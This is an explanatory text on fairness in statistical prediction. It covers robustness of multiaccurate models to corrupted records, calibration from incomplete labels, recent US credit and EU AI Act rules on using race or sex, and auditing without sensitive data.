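Data entry errors, unreliable sources and deliberate attacks can affect only one group's records, but ordinary training can spread the damage to everyone. Suppose a lender must approve everyone or refuse everyone, and 501 of 1,001 past applicants repaid. It approves everyone because most repaid. If a clerk records one repayment as a default, the data show 500 repayments and 501 defaults, and the same training procedure refuses everyone, including members of groups whose records are all correct.

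Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, propose a guarantee that keeps the damage local. For every group in a class, a change in the training records may alter the model's average prediction, multiplied by the group's share of the population, by at most

(change in the group's total recorded outcomes + group records added or removed) / n + ε,

where n is the original number of records. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 records belong to renters, and a faulty system marks 200 of their repayments as defaults. The first part of the bound is 200/10,000 = 0.02 for renters, so their average score may fall by about 20 percentage points. It is zero for homeowners, whose average score may barely move.

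Multiaccuracy provides most of this protection, because it ties the average score in each group to the average outcome in that group's own records. If the homeowners' records have not changed, a multiaccurate model gives the homeowners about the same average score as before. Hu and colleagues prove the guarantee for standard multiaccuracy algorithms when the corruption changes the population the records come from. They modify the algorithms for the harder case, where someone alters, adds or deletes individual records. They also prove that any useful algorithm with this kind of robustness must be multiaccurate.

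In experiments on the Adult income data, simple attacks that flipped outcomes in some groups or added records to them changed several standard models' predictions for other groups. A correction applied after training prevented this without lowering accuracy. The correction's guarantee covers only averages, so individual homeowners' scores can still change. The correction also doesn't help the renters, whose scores follow the faulty records. The lender has to repair those records or collect new ones.

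### Learning from incomplete labels

Records can also be correct but incomplete. A hospital may have a list of patients with a confirmed disease and a much larger set of untested patients. Researchers call this positive-unlabelled data, one form of weak supervision. Ordinary multicalibration compares each score with a known outcome, so it cannot use this data.

Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that the comparison does not require each person's outcome. Let π be the share of the population with the disease. Then for any group g,

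E[g(x)(y − f(x))] = π E[g(x) | y = 1] − E[g(x) f(x)].

The hospital can estimate the first average on the right from confirmed cases and the second from a random sample of all patients. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease and 30% of confirmed cases are under forty. Then 3% of all patients are under forty and have the disease. If 20% of all patients are under forty, the true disease rate in that group is 3/20, or 15%. A model that gives the group an average score of 10% underestimates its rate by five percentage points, and the hospital can correct this without testing any more patients. The same calculation works within ranges of scores, where multicalibration requires the model to be accurate.

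The answer depends heavily on π, the share of patients who have the disease. If π is only 6%, the same records imply a rate of 9% among patients under forty, so the model's scores are too high and the correction should lower them instead of raising them. The method also assumes that confirmed cases are typical of all cases, which can fail in the same way as using cost to measure need. If doctors often miss the disease in young women, young women will be underrepresented among confirmed cases, and the correction will lower their scores.

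Futami and Ishida also cover two other kinds of incomplete data. One is a pair of unlabelled samples with known but different shares of positive cases. The other contains only positive cases, each with the probability that a person with the same features would be positive. They tested estimates and corrections on four tabular datasets with six kinds of model, hiding the true outcomes from the method and using them only to check most of the results. The estimated errors were less reliable for the data with probabilities, probably because another model had supplied those probabilities. For the other two kinds of data, they mostly stayed close to the true errors.

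Corrections based on weak labels could improve models trained on either full or weak labels. Models trained on weak labels usually started with larger errors, so they had more room to improve. On image and text data, weak labels also improved calibration without a large loss of accuracy, though simple Platt scaling often did as well as the multigroup method. The multigroup method handles only yes-or-no outcomes, and halving its tolerance takes about sixteen times as much data. It looks most useful when outcomes are expensive to collect and the developer has a trustworthy estimate of how common they are.

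### When a correction uses race or sex

An accurate correction can still be unlawful. A decision list may contain a step such as "if the applicant is a woman, use model h", so two applicants who differ only in sex can get different decisions. US lawyers call this disparate treatment and distinguish it from disparate impact, which the consumer law organisation NCLC defines in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* as harm to a protected group from practices that look neutral. Lowering the average error for women may not excuse the step, since some individuals will still be refused because of their sex.

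Credit law has recently moved further from group-aware methods. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, declared that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. Its rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which extend credit to disadvantaged people. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

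Under the new rule, a US lender has less regulatory pressure to look for disparities and fewer lawful ways to correct them using race or sex. It can still correct the model for groups defined by permitted inputs, such as self-employed applicants with high debt. The rule covers only credit, and other fields have their own statutes. In employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so a hiring model that counts as an employment test could not lawfully use separate corrections for men and women.

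European law now lets more organisations use sensitive data to look for bias. The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity and health, for this purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. It gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences.

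The new Article 4a, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data only "exceptionally" and as far as is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had asked legislators in January to keep the strict necessity limit. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a timeline updated in October 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment lets providers begin checking for bias before then.

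Permission to process sensitive data for these purposes does not allow a lender to base decisions on it. A lender that uses ethnicity to find a badly served group, and then corrects its scores using income and rent history, seems to fit the new article well. The case is weaker for a lender that needs every applicant's ethnicity to choose a model, because it would have to process the data for every decision indefinitely. EU equality law also separately restricts treating groups differently, as it does for insurance premiums that depend on sex.

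### Auditing without sensitive data

A developer who is not allowed to collect sensitive data cannot apply a correction based on group membership or reliably check whether one is needed. Auditors sometimes guess race from names and addresses, but wrong guesses hide disparities. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the guess is right for 80% of each group, with mistakes unrelated to the model's errors. If the true error rates are 30% and 10%, the measured rates are 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

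An auditor can ask people to volunteer their race instead of guessing it, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A trusted outside body could hold the answers and give the lender only the error rates for each group. The lender could then check for disparities without its decision-makers learning anyone's race.

### Should predictions depend on group membership?

The main argument for group-aware prediction is accuracy. A model that ignores sex fits an average of the patterns for men and women and may fit the smaller group worse, so ignoring sex does not make it neutral. In the Broward County data, for example, a judge who interpreted the same COMPAS score the same way for men and women would overstate women's risk. Sex can also change what a medical test result means, so leaving it out could lead to missed diagnoses.

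One objection to using group membership in predictions is that people should not lose a loan or their freedom because of statistics about a group they did not choose to join. Defenders can reply that using postcodes also means judging people by statistics about others. But race and sex, unlike most inputs, have a history of being used to exclude people deliberately, and an institution that names them in a rule tells people that it treats them differently. The categories may also be too broad to describe the people they cover, and leaking a database of people's ethnicity or sexuality can seriously harm them.

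Biased records are also a practical objection to using group membership. In the healthcare cost example, the model that ignored race admitted black patients, and the more accurate group-aware model refused them. The case for using membership is therefore strongest when the outcome is trustworthy, such as a diagnosis that doctors have confirmed with a separate test. It is much weaker for outcomes such as arrests, which depend partly on how the police treat each group.

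Developers can often use group membership to find a problem and other information to fix it. Suppose a lender's audit shows that its model underestimates women's chance of repaying, and further work traces the error to career breaks, which the model treats as unemployment. The lender can then ask all applicants about career breaks. This also helps men who have taken time off to care for children, and the model no longer needs a separate rule for women.
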